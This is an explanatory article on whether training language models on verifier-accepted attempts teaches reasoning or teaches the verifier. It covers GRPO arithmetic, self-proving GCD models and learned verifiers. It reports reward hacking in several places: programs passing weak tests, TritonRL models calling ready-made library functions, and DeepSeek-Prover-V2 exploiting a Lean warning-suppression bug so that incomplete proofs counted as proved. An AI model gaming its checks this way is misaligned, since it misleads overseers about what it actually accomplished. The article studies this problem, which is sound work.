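# Whether training on successful proofs teaches reasoning or teaches the verifier

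## How models are trained on accepted attempts, and what learning the verifier would mean

A large language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text. Developers then train it further, and in mathematics and programming much of this training now uses the model's own attempts. The model tries a problem several times, a program called the verifier checks each attempt, and an update makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The verifier can be a proof assistant, a suite of software tests or a simple comparison with an answer key. Nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy, and the gains can be large. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese developer, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its R1-Zero model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, during such training.

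It is less clear what the model has learned when it improves this way. Training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, whether or not the solution is sound. The model may become competent in a way that holds up when someone checks its work by another method, or it may just get better at producing what that particular verifier accepts.

### From prompt to update

Training starts with a set of problems, each with a way to check attempts. The model being trained, called the policy, randomly samples several transcripts for each problem. A transcript is everything the model writes in one attempt, including its reasoning. The verifier checks either the whole transcript or only the final answer, and returns a verdict, usually 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected.

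Expert iteration discards the rejected transcripts, fine-tunes the model on the accepted ones, and samples again from the improved model. The method comes from work on self-play, and Zelikman, Wu and colleagues adapted it to reasoning in ordinary language in *STaR* (2022). They gave GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, ten worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for each of the 9,741 training questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer. When the model answered wrongly, they showed it the right answer as a hint, asked for a rationale leading to it, and added that rationale to the training set with the hint removed. They then fine-tuned the original model on this set and repeated the cycle until accuracy stopped rising. The final model scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times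 the size.

The procedure depends on Zelikman and colleagues' explicit assumption that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to incorrect ones. This is plausible on average, but the filter also keeps every lucky guess, along with whatever reasoning came before it. On CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, blind guessing succeeds one time in five.

Formal mathematics offers a much stricter filter. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), Polu and colleagues alternated proof search with training on the proofs found, which did far better than search alone with the same amount of computation. *Lean-STaR* (2024) describes fine-tuning a later prover on those of its own proofs that the proof assistant Lean accepted.

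Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes use of the rejected transcripts as well. Lambert and colleagues introduced the term in *Tulu 3* (2024). They took the usual recipe for training on human preferences, in which a second neural network scores each response, and put a verification function in that network's place. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

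where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $v$ the reward (10 for a correct answer in their runs, 0 otherwise). The KL term measures how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has drifted from the model it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Expert iteration is a close relative: Zelikman and colleagues showed that their loop approximates gradient ascent on a 0-or-1 reward, with the zeros wiping out every rejected attempt.

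The developers of R1-Zero used an update rule from Shao and colleagues' *DeepSeekMath* (2024), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. For a group of attempts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the transcript receives that same number. A positive advantage raises the probability of the transcript's tokens and a negative one lowers it. R1-Zero's training used groups of 16, with 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps.

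An invented example shows how the formula treats a wrong program that passes the tests. The task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and none of the tests uses a list with repeated numbers. The policy writes eight programs, of which six fail a test, one passes and is correct, and one passes by sorting the list and returning the next-to-last entry. That last program is wrong, because for the list 3, 5, 5 it returns 5 when the answer is 3. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Both accepted programs, including the wrong one, therefore get (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

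| Program | Advantage with the weak tests | Advantage if the tests included a repeated number |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | +1.73 | +2.65 |
| Sorts and takes the next-to-last entry | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| Each of the six that fail | −0.58 | −0.38 |

The wrong program gets the same advantage as the right one. (*OR Else* (2026) points out that implementations differ in how they compute the standard deviation. The other common convention gives both accepted programs +1.62 and the rejected ones −0.54.) The mistake also lowers the right program's advantage, which would have been +2.65 had it been the only one accepted. The effect is worst on hard problems. If a share $p$ of the group passes, each accepted attempt gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows as acceptance becomes rarer. So if the policy finds no correct program and a single wrong one is accepted, the wrong one gets the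 full +2.65.

Expert iteration has the same weakness, because the wrong program goes into the fine-tuning set along with the right one. The only difference is that it leaves out the six failed attempts instead of training the model to make them less likely.

Both methods can only reinforce attempts that the policy already makes at least occasionally. Some of the improvement may therefore be selection, in which existing behaviours become more or less frequent but no new ones appear. *DeepSeekMath* contains early evidence of this. On two mathematics benchmarks, GRPO (there with a learned reward model) raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but did not raise pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is accepted. Shao and colleagues concluded that training had raised the probability of correct answers that were already among the model's likely ones.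 Such selection is still useful, and it can occur without any fault in the verifier.

### Verifiers and their errors

Answer matching is the kind of verification that takes the least computation. A program extracts the final answer, tidies the notation and compares the result with a key. Its errors are mostly false negatives, meaning correct outputs that the verifier rejects. For example, a comparison of strings may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at least 99% of the answers accepted by rule-based mathematics checkers are correct, but that these checkers accept on average only 86 to 93% of correct answers. Answer matchers also produce a few false positives, meaning wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. One audit in the survey found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the key was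 10,000 or larger.

Unit tests compare a program's outputs with the expected ones on chosen inputs, so they tend to produce false positives, such as the next-to-last-entry program above. *TritonRL* (2025) describes a real example, in which models asked to write custom low-level routines for graphics processors instead called ready-made functions from the PyTorch library. The tests passed because the outputs were right.

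A proof assistant checks the argument itself. Most language-model work with proof assistants uses Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check each proof. A person or a model writes a formal statement and a proof script. Lean's software expands the script into a complete formal proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that proof against the rules of logic. Since the kernel is small, experts can examine it closely, and wrong proofs very rarely get past it. But the software that reads the script and reports the result is far larger, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model for writing Lean proofs, learned to use a flaw in it. The kernel also checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks, by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, with 4,833 findings,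 which include statements that hold vacuously and statements that nobody could prove.

When no program can check an answer, developers use another language model as a judge. This allows training on essays or medical advice, but judges lean towards accepting, and researchers have got some to approve a response that consisted of a single colon.

Whether an accepted output is a false positive depends on the task. A lucky guess succeeds if the task is to produce the right number, but by Gupta and Joshi's definition it is a false positive if the task is to reason validly to that number. Most verifiers of final answers don't measure whether the reasoning was valid. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the problem in a setting where rules written as code made it possible to check both a decision and its explanation. A verifier that scored only the decision picked the unfaithful explanation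 over the faithful one 50.4% of the time, which is about chance.

Many false positives never affect training, because the policy never produces them. A false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce it often enough for training to reinforce it. Experiments with planted errors suggest that whether a verifier's false positives are exploitable matters more than its overall error rate.

### Telling the two kinds of learning apart

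The check that pays the reward, or selects the training data, is the training verifier. A reference verifier is a stricter or different check that someone applies only to score the trained model. For the same set of outputs,

$$\text{verifier gap}=\text{pass rate under the training verifier}-\text{pass rate under the reference verifier}.$$

A model has learned the verifier to the extent that this gap widens during training. The gap must also be measured before training, because an untrained model will write some programs that pass weak tests. The reference verifier needs checking too, because if it rejects correct outputs, it will create a gap even when the model's programs are right. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends a similar comparison before training starts, between permissive and stricter versions of the intended verifier.

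A model has learned the task to the extent that its gains persist when the test conditions change. Researchers can change the verifier, as above, or the surface form, by renaming the variables, rewording the problem, or asking for the program in another language. They can also change the domain, for example by testing whether practice on mathematics helps with physics. A model whose gains vanish under stricter tests has learned something false about the task. Failure in a new domain doesn't necessarily show this, because a model that improves at algebra but not at chemistry may simply have learned algebra.

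*Tulu 3* gives a modest example of gains limited to the benchmarks that training targeted. RLVR raised its eight-billion-parameter model's scores on the three targeted benchmarks by 3.3, 1.7 and 1.3 points. On the other nine, the changes ranged from −1.7 to +1.0 points and averaged slightly below zero. The targeted gains are probably slightly overstated, because the developers chose the final checkpoint by its scores on two of those three benchmarks.

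Learning the task and learning the verifier do not exclude each other, and some arithmetic shows why. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) draws on a known result for the policy that exactly maximises reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

All accepted responses to a prompt have the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their relative odds unchanged. Suppose a starting model writes a correct program 18% of the time, a wrong program that passes 2% of the time, and a failing program the other 80%. If training continues until nearly all its programs pass, about 90% will be correct and 10% wrong. The model is then correct five times as often, but the verifier gap has grown from 2 percentage points to 10. On a problem where the starting model's only passing programs are wrong, the same training makes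 it write wrong programs that pass nearly every time.

Actual training need not keep the odds fixed, because each update changes parameters that all responses share. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what can happen then, on the assumption that the verifier rejects no correct response. Let $p$ be the probability of acceptance and $q$ the share of errors among accepted responses. The rate of correct responses is $p(1-q)$, and it changes over time at the rate

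$$(1-q)\,\dot p-p\,\dot q .$$

Suppose the verifier accepts a share $p$ of responses, and a share $q$ of those accepted are wrong. Raising $p$ adds correct responses and raising $q$ removes them, so correctness falls while reward rises whenever $p$ is increasing and $p\,\dot q$ exceeds $(1-q)\,\dot p$, where dots denote rates of change during training. The share of errors can grow because accepted errors are rewarded directly, or because an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones happens to favour these errors even more. Moya and colleagues also produced this combination of rising reward and falling correctness in a language model.

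They also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. The proof compares two possible worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are wrong. Because the verdicts are identical, the updates and logs are identical too. A person who reads the transcripts can do better, but only by using a judgement of correctness that did not come from the verifier. A reference verifier provides such judgements systematically.

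Learning the answer format is a harmless case of learning the verifier. Suppose a model solves half its problems but puts only four in five of its correct answers in the box where the verifier looks. It scores 40%. Training teaches it to use the box every time, and its score rises to 50%. It has learned no mathematics, but the verifier hasn't accepted any wrong answers either. A reference verifier that finds answers anywhere in the text would give it 50% both before and after training, so the training verifier's score goes from 10 points below the reference score to equal with it. Developers often want models to learn the format and reward it directly. R1-Zero, for example, earned part of its reward for putting its reasoning between prescribed tags. But readers can mistake the 10-point gain for better reasoning. A gain of that size is realistic, since *Tulu 3* found that more flexible answer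 extraction alone could raise scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

### Two positions

Some researchers hold that a programmatic verifier removes the problem. Srivastava and Aggarwal write in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker." *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same case, arguing that a policy can find errors in a learned reward model, whereas a deterministic check contains no such model. DeepSeek-AI chose rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit neural reward models in large training runs. *DeepSeek-R1* is more cautious than the survey and says that success depends on a reliable reward signal.

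Others hold that training rewards whatever the verifier accepts, and that a deterministic verifier can still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi note that the mathematical analysis of GRPO's success applies to any 0-or-1 reward, so GRPO amplifies false positives too. Moya and colleagues reach the same view from the training objective, which contains the probability of acceptance but no term for correctness. Helff and colleagues, in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), add that a model can leave the tests and scoring code untouched and still produce outputs that pass the check without doing the reasoning the task was meant to require.

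The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Srivastava and Aggarwal warn, in the same discussion, that a policy will exploit the gaps in an incomplete test suite, and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* makes an exception for weak test cases. That exception covers much of programming, since a compiler establishes only that code compiles, which is seldom the task. The remaining dispute is mostly empirical. It concerns how often real verifiers accept wrong outputs that a policy can reach, and whether training makes the policy worse or only exposes faults the starting model already had. *Wrong the Same Way* finds the recent literature split on this. When a verifier accepts no wrong outputs, the two positions lead to the same prediction, and if a model's gains still fail to carry over, false positives cannot be the reason.

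## A sound verifier: models that prove greatest common divisors

For some tasks, a program can check answers without ever accepting a wrong one. Finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is such a task, and in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to give the GCD together with a short proof. They wanted more than high average accuracy, because a model that answers 99% of test questions correctly may still be wrong on the one question a user cares about, and the user can't tell from its score. Their "Self-Proving" models prove each answer to a fixed verifier, so the user can check answers one at a time.

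### Completeness and soundness

The idea comes from interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory. A prover with unlimited computing power claims that $y$ is the correct output for an input $x$. A verifier with limited computing time, which has no reason to trust the prover, may send it queries over several rounds and then accepts or rejects. Write $F^*(x)$ for the correct output. Completeness means that some honest prover $P^*$ always gets correct outputs accepted:

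$$\Pr\big[\langle V,P^*\rangle(x,F^*(x))\text{ accepts}\big]=1\quad\text{for every }x.$$

Soundness means that no prover can get a wrong output accepted, except with a small probability $s$, the soundness error:

$$\Pr\big[\langle V,P\rangle(x,y)\text{ accepts}\big]\le s\quad\text{for every }P,\ x\text{ and }y\neq F^*(x).$$

The verifier must also do less work than the honest prover, or it could simply compute the answer itself.

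Soundness has to hold against every prover because training keeps changing the prover. A guarantee that covered only provers already tested would not cover the new ones that training produces. The definition also covers provers that have the verifier's code.

It would be unrealistic to ask a trained model to succeed on every input, as the honest prover does. Nor is it necessary, since a failed proof leaves the user without an answer but doesn't mislead anyone. Amit and colleagues therefore measure the model's success as an average over a distribution $\mu$ of inputs, and call it verifiability:

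$$\mathrm{ver}(\theta)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim P_\theta(x)}\big[\langle V,P_\theta\rangle(x,y)\text{ accepts}\big].$$

A model with verifiability $\beta$ gives the correct output with probability at least $\beta-s$, because wrong outputs can account for at most $s$ of the acceptances. So if the reference verifier compares answers with the true ones, the verifier gap is at most $s$.

### Checking a greatest common divisor

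The GCD verifier sends no queries and has a soundness error of zero. For inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$, the model supplies its answer $y$ and two integers $z_0$ and $z_1$, known as Bézout coefficients. The verifier accepts if $z_0x_0+z_1x_1=y$ and $y$ divides both inputs.

Given 212 and 159, the model outputs 53 with the coefficients 1 and −1. The verifier computes 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53, checks that 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53, and accepts. It would reject 51, which does not divide 212. It would also reject 1, which divides both numbers, because every integer combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53 and so cannot equal 1. For any inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$ with integer coefficients $z_0$ and $z_1$, every common divisor of the inputs also divides $z_0x_0+z_1x_1$, so if that sum is itself a common divisor, no other can be larger.

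The honest prover is the extended Euclidean algorithm, which finds the GCD by repeated division and keeps track of a coefficient as it goes. For 46 and 39 it produces these rows:

| Number | Coefficient of 46 | Quotient |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1 | 1 |
| 39 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | −11 | |

Each row's quotient is how many times the next row's number goes into that row's number. Subtracting that many copies of the next row from the current row gives the number and coefficient two rows down. The last row gives the GCD, 1, and the coefficient −11, from which the other coefficient follows as (1 + 11 × 46)/39 = 13. The verifier checks only that −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = −506 + 507 = 1 and that 1 divides both inputs, so it doesn't use any of these rows. Other proofs would also pass, such as the one with coefficients 28 and −33, since 28 × 46 − 33 × 39 = 1,288 − 1,287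 = 1.

### Training the prover

In transcript learning, the developer runs the honest prover on many inputs, records the accepted transcripts and trains the model to reproduce them. Let $\alpha_s$ be the probability that the model assigns to token $s$ of the prover's part of a transcript, given everything before it. With learning rate $\lambda$, each transcript changes the parameters by

$$\lambda\,\prod_s\alpha_s\,\sum_s\nabla_\theta\log\alpha_s.$$

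On average, this follows the gradient of the agreement $A(\theta)$, the probability that the model reproduces the honest transcript exactly. The verifier accepts every honest transcript, so agreement is a lower bound on verifiability, and raising agreement raises that bound. The bound may be loose, because the verifier also accepts proofs that differ from the honest transcript. For example, it would accept a proof of the GCD of 46 and 39 that used the coefficients 28 and −33, but that proof would not count toward agreement if the honest transcript used different coefficients.

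Annotated transcript learning puts the first few rows of the Euclidean algorithm before the coefficients. The model learns to write these rows too, as intermediate working. A simple program removes them before the proof reaches the verifier, so the verifier never checks them.

In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback (RLVF), the model samples its own answers and proofs and, as in expert iteration, learns only from those the verifier accepts, so it needs no honest prover. Amit and colleagues prove that on average the updates follow the gradient of verifiability, so they reinforce any valid pair of coefficients. Because the method needs some accepted proofs to start from, Amit and colleagues used transcript learning first. They describe RLVR as a later implementation of RLVF with a KL penalty.

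Their convergence theorem covers transcript learning only. It assumes that:

- the agreement $A(\theta)$ is concave in the parameters, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck on a lower peak;
- the gradients of the model's log-probabilities have norm at most $B_{\mathrm{Lip}}$;
- some parameter vector of norm less than $B_{\mathrm{Norm}}$ reaches an agreement of at least $1-\varepsilon/2$;
- the prover sends at most $C$ tokens.

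Training on

$$N\ge\frac{4\,C^2B_{\mathrm{Norm}}^2B_{\mathrm{Lip}}^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

transcripts then gives an expected verifiability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The proof uses a standard result on gradient ascent, by which the expected agreement after $N$ steps falls short of the best available by at most $CB_{\mathrm{Norm}}B_{\mathrm{Lip}}/\sqrt N$. At the stated $N$ this is $\varepsilon/2$, and the best available may itself fall short of 1 by another $\varepsilon/2$. With the other quantities fixed, doubling the length of the proof quadruples the number of transcripts required.

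Amit and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks generally violate the concavity assumption, so the theorem can't explain why their own models learned. There is no matching result for RLVF either. Paradise (2026), one of the four researchers, still lists it as future work in the lecture *Self-Proving Models*.

### What the models learned to prove

Amit and colleagues trained transformers with 6.3 million parameters from scratch. They drew integers up to 10,000 from a log-uniform distribution, so about half were 100 or less, and wrote them in base 210. Transcript learning ran for 100,000 batches of 1,024 examples. They then tested each model on 1,000 new pairs from the same distribution.

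| Training | Correct GCD | Proof accepted | Verifier gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | no proof given | |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% | −38.5 |
| Transcripts, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% | −20.6 |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% | −2.6 |

The gaps are negative, as soundness requires. In the first version of the paper, Amit and colleagues report that after plain transcript learning, the model gave the right GCD with an invalid proof on 38.5% of pairs. RLVF then raised the acceptance rate by 18 points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The model had got better at finding coefficients rather than GCDs, though anyone who saw only the acceptance rate might think otherwise. This resembles learning to put answers in the right box, except that finding valid coefficients is real mathematical work.

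The size of the RLVF gain is uncertain because the paper gives different starting points for the run. Its results table implies a rise from 60.3% to 78.3%, the text gives 40% to 79.3%, and the learning curve's caption puts the starting model at 48%. The run took four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor, whereas each run in the annotation experiments took about 75 minutes.

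Longer annotations led to more accepted proofs, but the models learned more than how to write out the Euclidean algorithm row by row. If they had learned only that, a model trained on three rows could prove only the pairs that the algorithm finishes within three steps, which make up 47% of the distribution. The limit would be 63% for four rows and 75% for five. Every model beat its limit, so each must have proved some pairs for which training never showed the complete working. The unannotated model saw no working at all and still proved 60.3%. How the networks handle the steps they don't write down remains unknown.

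Notation also affected verifiability. Amit and colleagues trained separate models in 68 number bases, with 17 bases for each number of distinct prime factors from one to four. Verifiability rose by a few percentage points as the number of distinct prime factors increased. In base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, the last digit alone is enough to tell whether a number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The GCD itself doesn't depend on the base, so the networks were probably relying in part on patterns in the digits. The experiment measured how notation affects learning. Testing whether a trained model can cope with a change of notation would require training it in one base and testing it in another.

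### The limits of a sound verifier

When the verifier accepts 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the answer is correct however the model found it, so acceptance doesn't show which method the model used. The verifier checks only the answer and two coefficients, and it would accept them whether they came from Euclid's algorithm, a memorised table or a lucky guess.

The verifier's acceptance of one answer also doesn't show that the model will get the next one right. The 96% is an average over pairs like those in training, and the model might do much worse on seven-digit numbers. Soundness doesn't make the model generalise, but the verifier would still reject every wrong answer, so a user would get no answer instead of a false one.

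The same holds for other tasks. Each new function needs its own verifier and, with these methods, its own trained model. One goal Paradise lists for future research is a single model that could prove its answers to many verifiers.

A model can learn the wrong lesson even from valid proofs. When proofs are hard to find, a developer can choose the solution first and build a problem around it. Suppose the task is to certify a prime $p$ by giving the factors of $p-1$. Factoring $p-1$ is hard in general, but a developer can easily pick some factors, multiply them, add one and test whether the result is prime. Every transcript made this way is valid, but Amit and colleagues warn that a model may learn the patterns of the construction instead of a general way of reasoning. They recommend varied generators and tests on inputs from outside the training distribution.

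### When the verifier is learned too

In theory, sound verifiers exist for many problems, including every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with memory polynomial in the length of the input. In practice, Paradise notes, the verifiers used in this kind of training "have rarely been provably sound", and even proof assistants come with surrounding software whose flaws some provers have learned to exploit. Where nobody can write a verifier by hand, researchers can train one, sometimes alongside the prover in a prover-verifier game. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, hypothesise that learned verifiers will scale best to real systems. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, require more than good average performance from a model used as a checker in their protocol. Its chance of passing a false claim must have a known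 bound for every strategy the prover could adopt.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work out how many examples it takes to learn a verifier that judges reasoning step by step. They assume that the learner chooses from a class $H$ of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. In the simplest setting the learner receives reasoning traces from some distribution, each labelled as correct or marked at its first faulty step. It then picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on

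$$\frac1\varepsilon\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

traces. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that candidate errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new traces from the same distribution. With a million candidates and both tolerances at 1%, about 1,840 traces are enough.

This guarantee fails once the reasoner responds to the verdicts. If the verifier flags the fifth step of a trace, the model may replace that step and retry until the verifier accepts. The edited traces no longer come from the original distribution, and each retry is another chance to produce an error that the verifier misses. Reinforcement learning causes the same problem because it changes the policy's parameters, so the verifier's 1% error rate on the original distribution does not bound its error rate after training.

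Balcan and colleagues therefore study verifiers that, on most problems, reject every faulty trace, including ones unlike any in the training data. They assume a finite set of possible reasoning steps and a trusted source of correct proofs. If each problem has only a few correct proofs and the learner sees them all, it can use every departure from them as a negative example. The formula above then still applies, with problems in place of traces.

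A learner needs far more examples when a problem has many correct proofs and it sees only one at random. A cautious learner can accept a trace only if every candidate consistent with the examples accepts it. It will never pass a faulty trace, but the number of examples it needs to recognise most correct ones grows with the number of candidates, $|H|$, instead of its logarithm. Balcan and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case. For some classes of a million candidates, a learner that must accept at least half the correct proofs still has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting faulty ones after 250,000 examples. Extra structure can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. If the candidates differ only in which of $n$ axioms they allow, there are $2^n$ of them, but the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to $n$. In all these settings the trusted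 source defines which proofs count as correct, so the learned verifier may reject a valid argument that the source would never have produced.

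## Two Lean provers that learned flaws in the checking software

The GCD verifier is a few lines of arithmetic, so little in it could go wrong. A training verifier built on Lean has many more parts. Besides the kernel, it includes the front end, which reads the model's file and prints warnings and errors, and the developer's script, which turns these messages into a reward.

A prover could earn that reward without solving the problem if the kernel accepted an invalid proof, if the software around the kernel reported success for something the kernel never approved, or if the formal statement didn't match what its author meant, so that a valid proof answered the wrong question. In 2025 and 2026, two provers learned to exploit the software around the kernel. No one found a fault in the kernel itself in either case.

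### A skill with cardinal numbers

DeepSeek-AI released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025 in 7-billion and 671-billion-parameter versions. To produce its first training examples, the developers had DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, break hard problems into subgoals, which a 7B prover then tried to prove one at a time. InfoQ (2025) reported that they chose problems this prover couldn't solve whole but whose subgoals it had all proved, and combined the subgoal proofs into complete proofs. They paired each complete proof with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning in ordinary language.

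The finished models can write Lean code straight away, in the direct mode, or reason at length in words first, in the reasoning mode. The developers trained the direct mode by expert iteration. They improved the reasoning mode further with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 if it didn't.

PutnamBench is a set of problems from the Putnam, an American and Canadian mathematics competition for undergraduates, translated into Lean. The 671B model solved 49 of the 658 problems, far more than any earlier prover. The first version of the paper also reported, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", that the 7B model in direct mode had solved 13 problems that the 671B model couldn't, which brought the combined total to 62. The developers noticed that the 7B model's proofs often took a detour through cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and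 they printed two of these proofs in an appendix.

The developers' own scores already looked odd:

| Model and mode | miniF2F test (8,192 attempts) | ProofNet test (1,024 attempts) | PutnamBench (1,024 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, direct | 75.0% | 24.7% | 23 of 658 |
| 7B, reasoning | 82.0% | 29.6% | 11 of 658 |
| 671B, direct | 78.3% | 31.2% | 16 of 658 |
| 671B, reasoning | 88.9% | 37.1% | 49 of 658 |

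The 7B model in direct mode was the weakest of the four on miniF2F, which consists mostly of school competition problems, and on ProofNet, which comes from undergraduate textbooks. On PutnamBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks, it came second and solved twice as many problems as it did when it reasoned first. The developers interpreted this pattern as real skill at one kind of problem, which could explain it.

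### What Lean users found

On 30 April 2025, Jiang (2025) posted about the new PutnamBench record in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread on the Lean community's public chat forum. The next day Wang Jingting, who had been trying out the 7B model, replied that the two proofs in the appendix didn't seem to prove anything.

Both proofs used a command that makes Lean search its library for a way to finish the current step. If the search fails, Lean fills the gap with a placeholder so that a person can continue the proof and fill the gap later. Lean normally warns that the theorem is incomplete. Other users ran the two proofs through their own tools that afternoon and found them incomplete. They also found a third false proof among the miniF2F solutions that DeepSeek had published.

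It took them another day to work out why DeepSeek's check had passed these proofs. Thomas Zhu first attributed part of it to coincidence, but retracted much of that after more tests. In Lean 4.12 and earlier, including the 4.9 that DeepSeek used, a failed search could suppress the warnings and errors that should have followed it. The detour through cardinal numbers triggered this problem. Lean then silently left the theorem out of its record of proved results, so the kernel never approved it. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, said that its script relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one should work the same way. Because Lean gave no warning, the script counted the theorem as proved.

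Zhu suggested that the "skill discovery" was really "discovering the skill to exploit a bug in the proving environment".

Forum users disagreed about whose bug it was. Patrick Massot, a mathematician, mostly blamed the training pipeline because it never confirmed that the kernel had accepted the proof. Jason Rute, a researcher in machine learning for theorem proving, replied that nearly all Lean users rely on the ordinary output and never run an external check. Massot is right that the kernel's guarantee was never broken, since it covers only proofs that reach the kernel. Lean's messages carry no such guarantee. They help people who want to find their own mistakes. A person who runs a failed search sees hundreds of lines of suggestions and knows that the proof isn't finished, but a script that only looks for warnings can't detect this, so it lacks the soundness of the GCD verifier.

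Some evidence suggests that the model picked up this habit in training. Xin said he had never seen the search command in proofs by the previous version. Zhu pointed out that the 7B model also brought in cardinal numbers where the problem gave no reason to. But DeepSeek has published no counts of such proofs over the course of training, so it is unclear how fast the habit spread or whether expert iteration or GRPO contributed more.

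Rute wondered why the model didn't use the trick everywhere, given that it could "prove" anything. One reply was that training hadn't gone on long enough. Auguste Poiroux suggested that the model might have fallen back on the command when it was stuck on a subgoal. This is still a guess, but it would fit how GRPO works, because a false proof gets its largest advantage on problems where no other attempt passes, and there are more of those for a 7B model than for a 671B model.

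### How many results fell

The early criticism was too broad, because the two PutnamBench proofs in the appendix were nonsense but the 49 counted towards the record were not. InfoQ quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, as saying the forum discussion suggested that the PutnamBench proofs "are nonsense".

George Tsoukalas, who runs the PutnamBench leaderboard, used a stricter tool, SafeVerify, to check the proofs DeepSeek submitted for all 49 problems. On 3 June he reported in Jiang's thread that all of them had passed. The count still dropped to 47 because he also compared the formal statements with the original problems and found mistakes in two that made them much easier. So the 671B model lost none of its PutnamBench results to the reporting bug. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, which presents a later prover, also gives the record as 47.

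Users also rechecked the 439 miniF2F solutions DeepSeek had published, using stricter checks than DeepSeek's. Of these, 438 passed, a difference of about 0.2 percentage points, although one of them needed about 18 gigabytes of memory to check. The one false proof was for a validation problem, so the headline test score didn't change.

| Result | First reported | After rechecking | Reason for the change |
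|---|---|---|---|
| 671B model on PutnamBench | 49 | 47 | Two misstated theorems |
| miniF2F test problems | 217 of 244 | 217 of 244 | |
| miniF2F validation problems | 222 of 244 | 221 of 244 | Reporting bug |
| Extra PutnamBench problems from the 7B model | 13 | Unknown | Reporting bug |

It is less clear how many of the proofs for the 13 extra problems are false. According to an August 2025 post in Jiang's thread, the revised paper acknowledges that the 7B model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. Only the two proofs in the appendix are publicly known to be false. If all 13 were, the 7B model would have 10 solutions left in direct mode, close to the 11 it found in reasoning mode. This makes it plausible, though not certain, that most or all of the 13 are false.

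The revised paper also says that the 671B model's outputs don't show this behaviour. The user who wrote the August post doubted this because the false miniF2F proof had counted towards a table of problems solved by the 671B model, and one category in that table had since gone from 18 solved to 17. But according to the original caption, the developers collected the validation results throughout the training curriculum and used the 671B model only on problems that were still unsolved. DeepSeek-V3 and a 7B prover had already solved 220 of the 222 problems, including all 18 in that category. So the false proof probably came from the smaller prover. It probably also went into the training data, since the developers used the proofs they collected for training.

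### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

SafeVerify correctly passed the proofs of the two misstated PutnamBench problems, because they were valid proofs of the formal statements as written.

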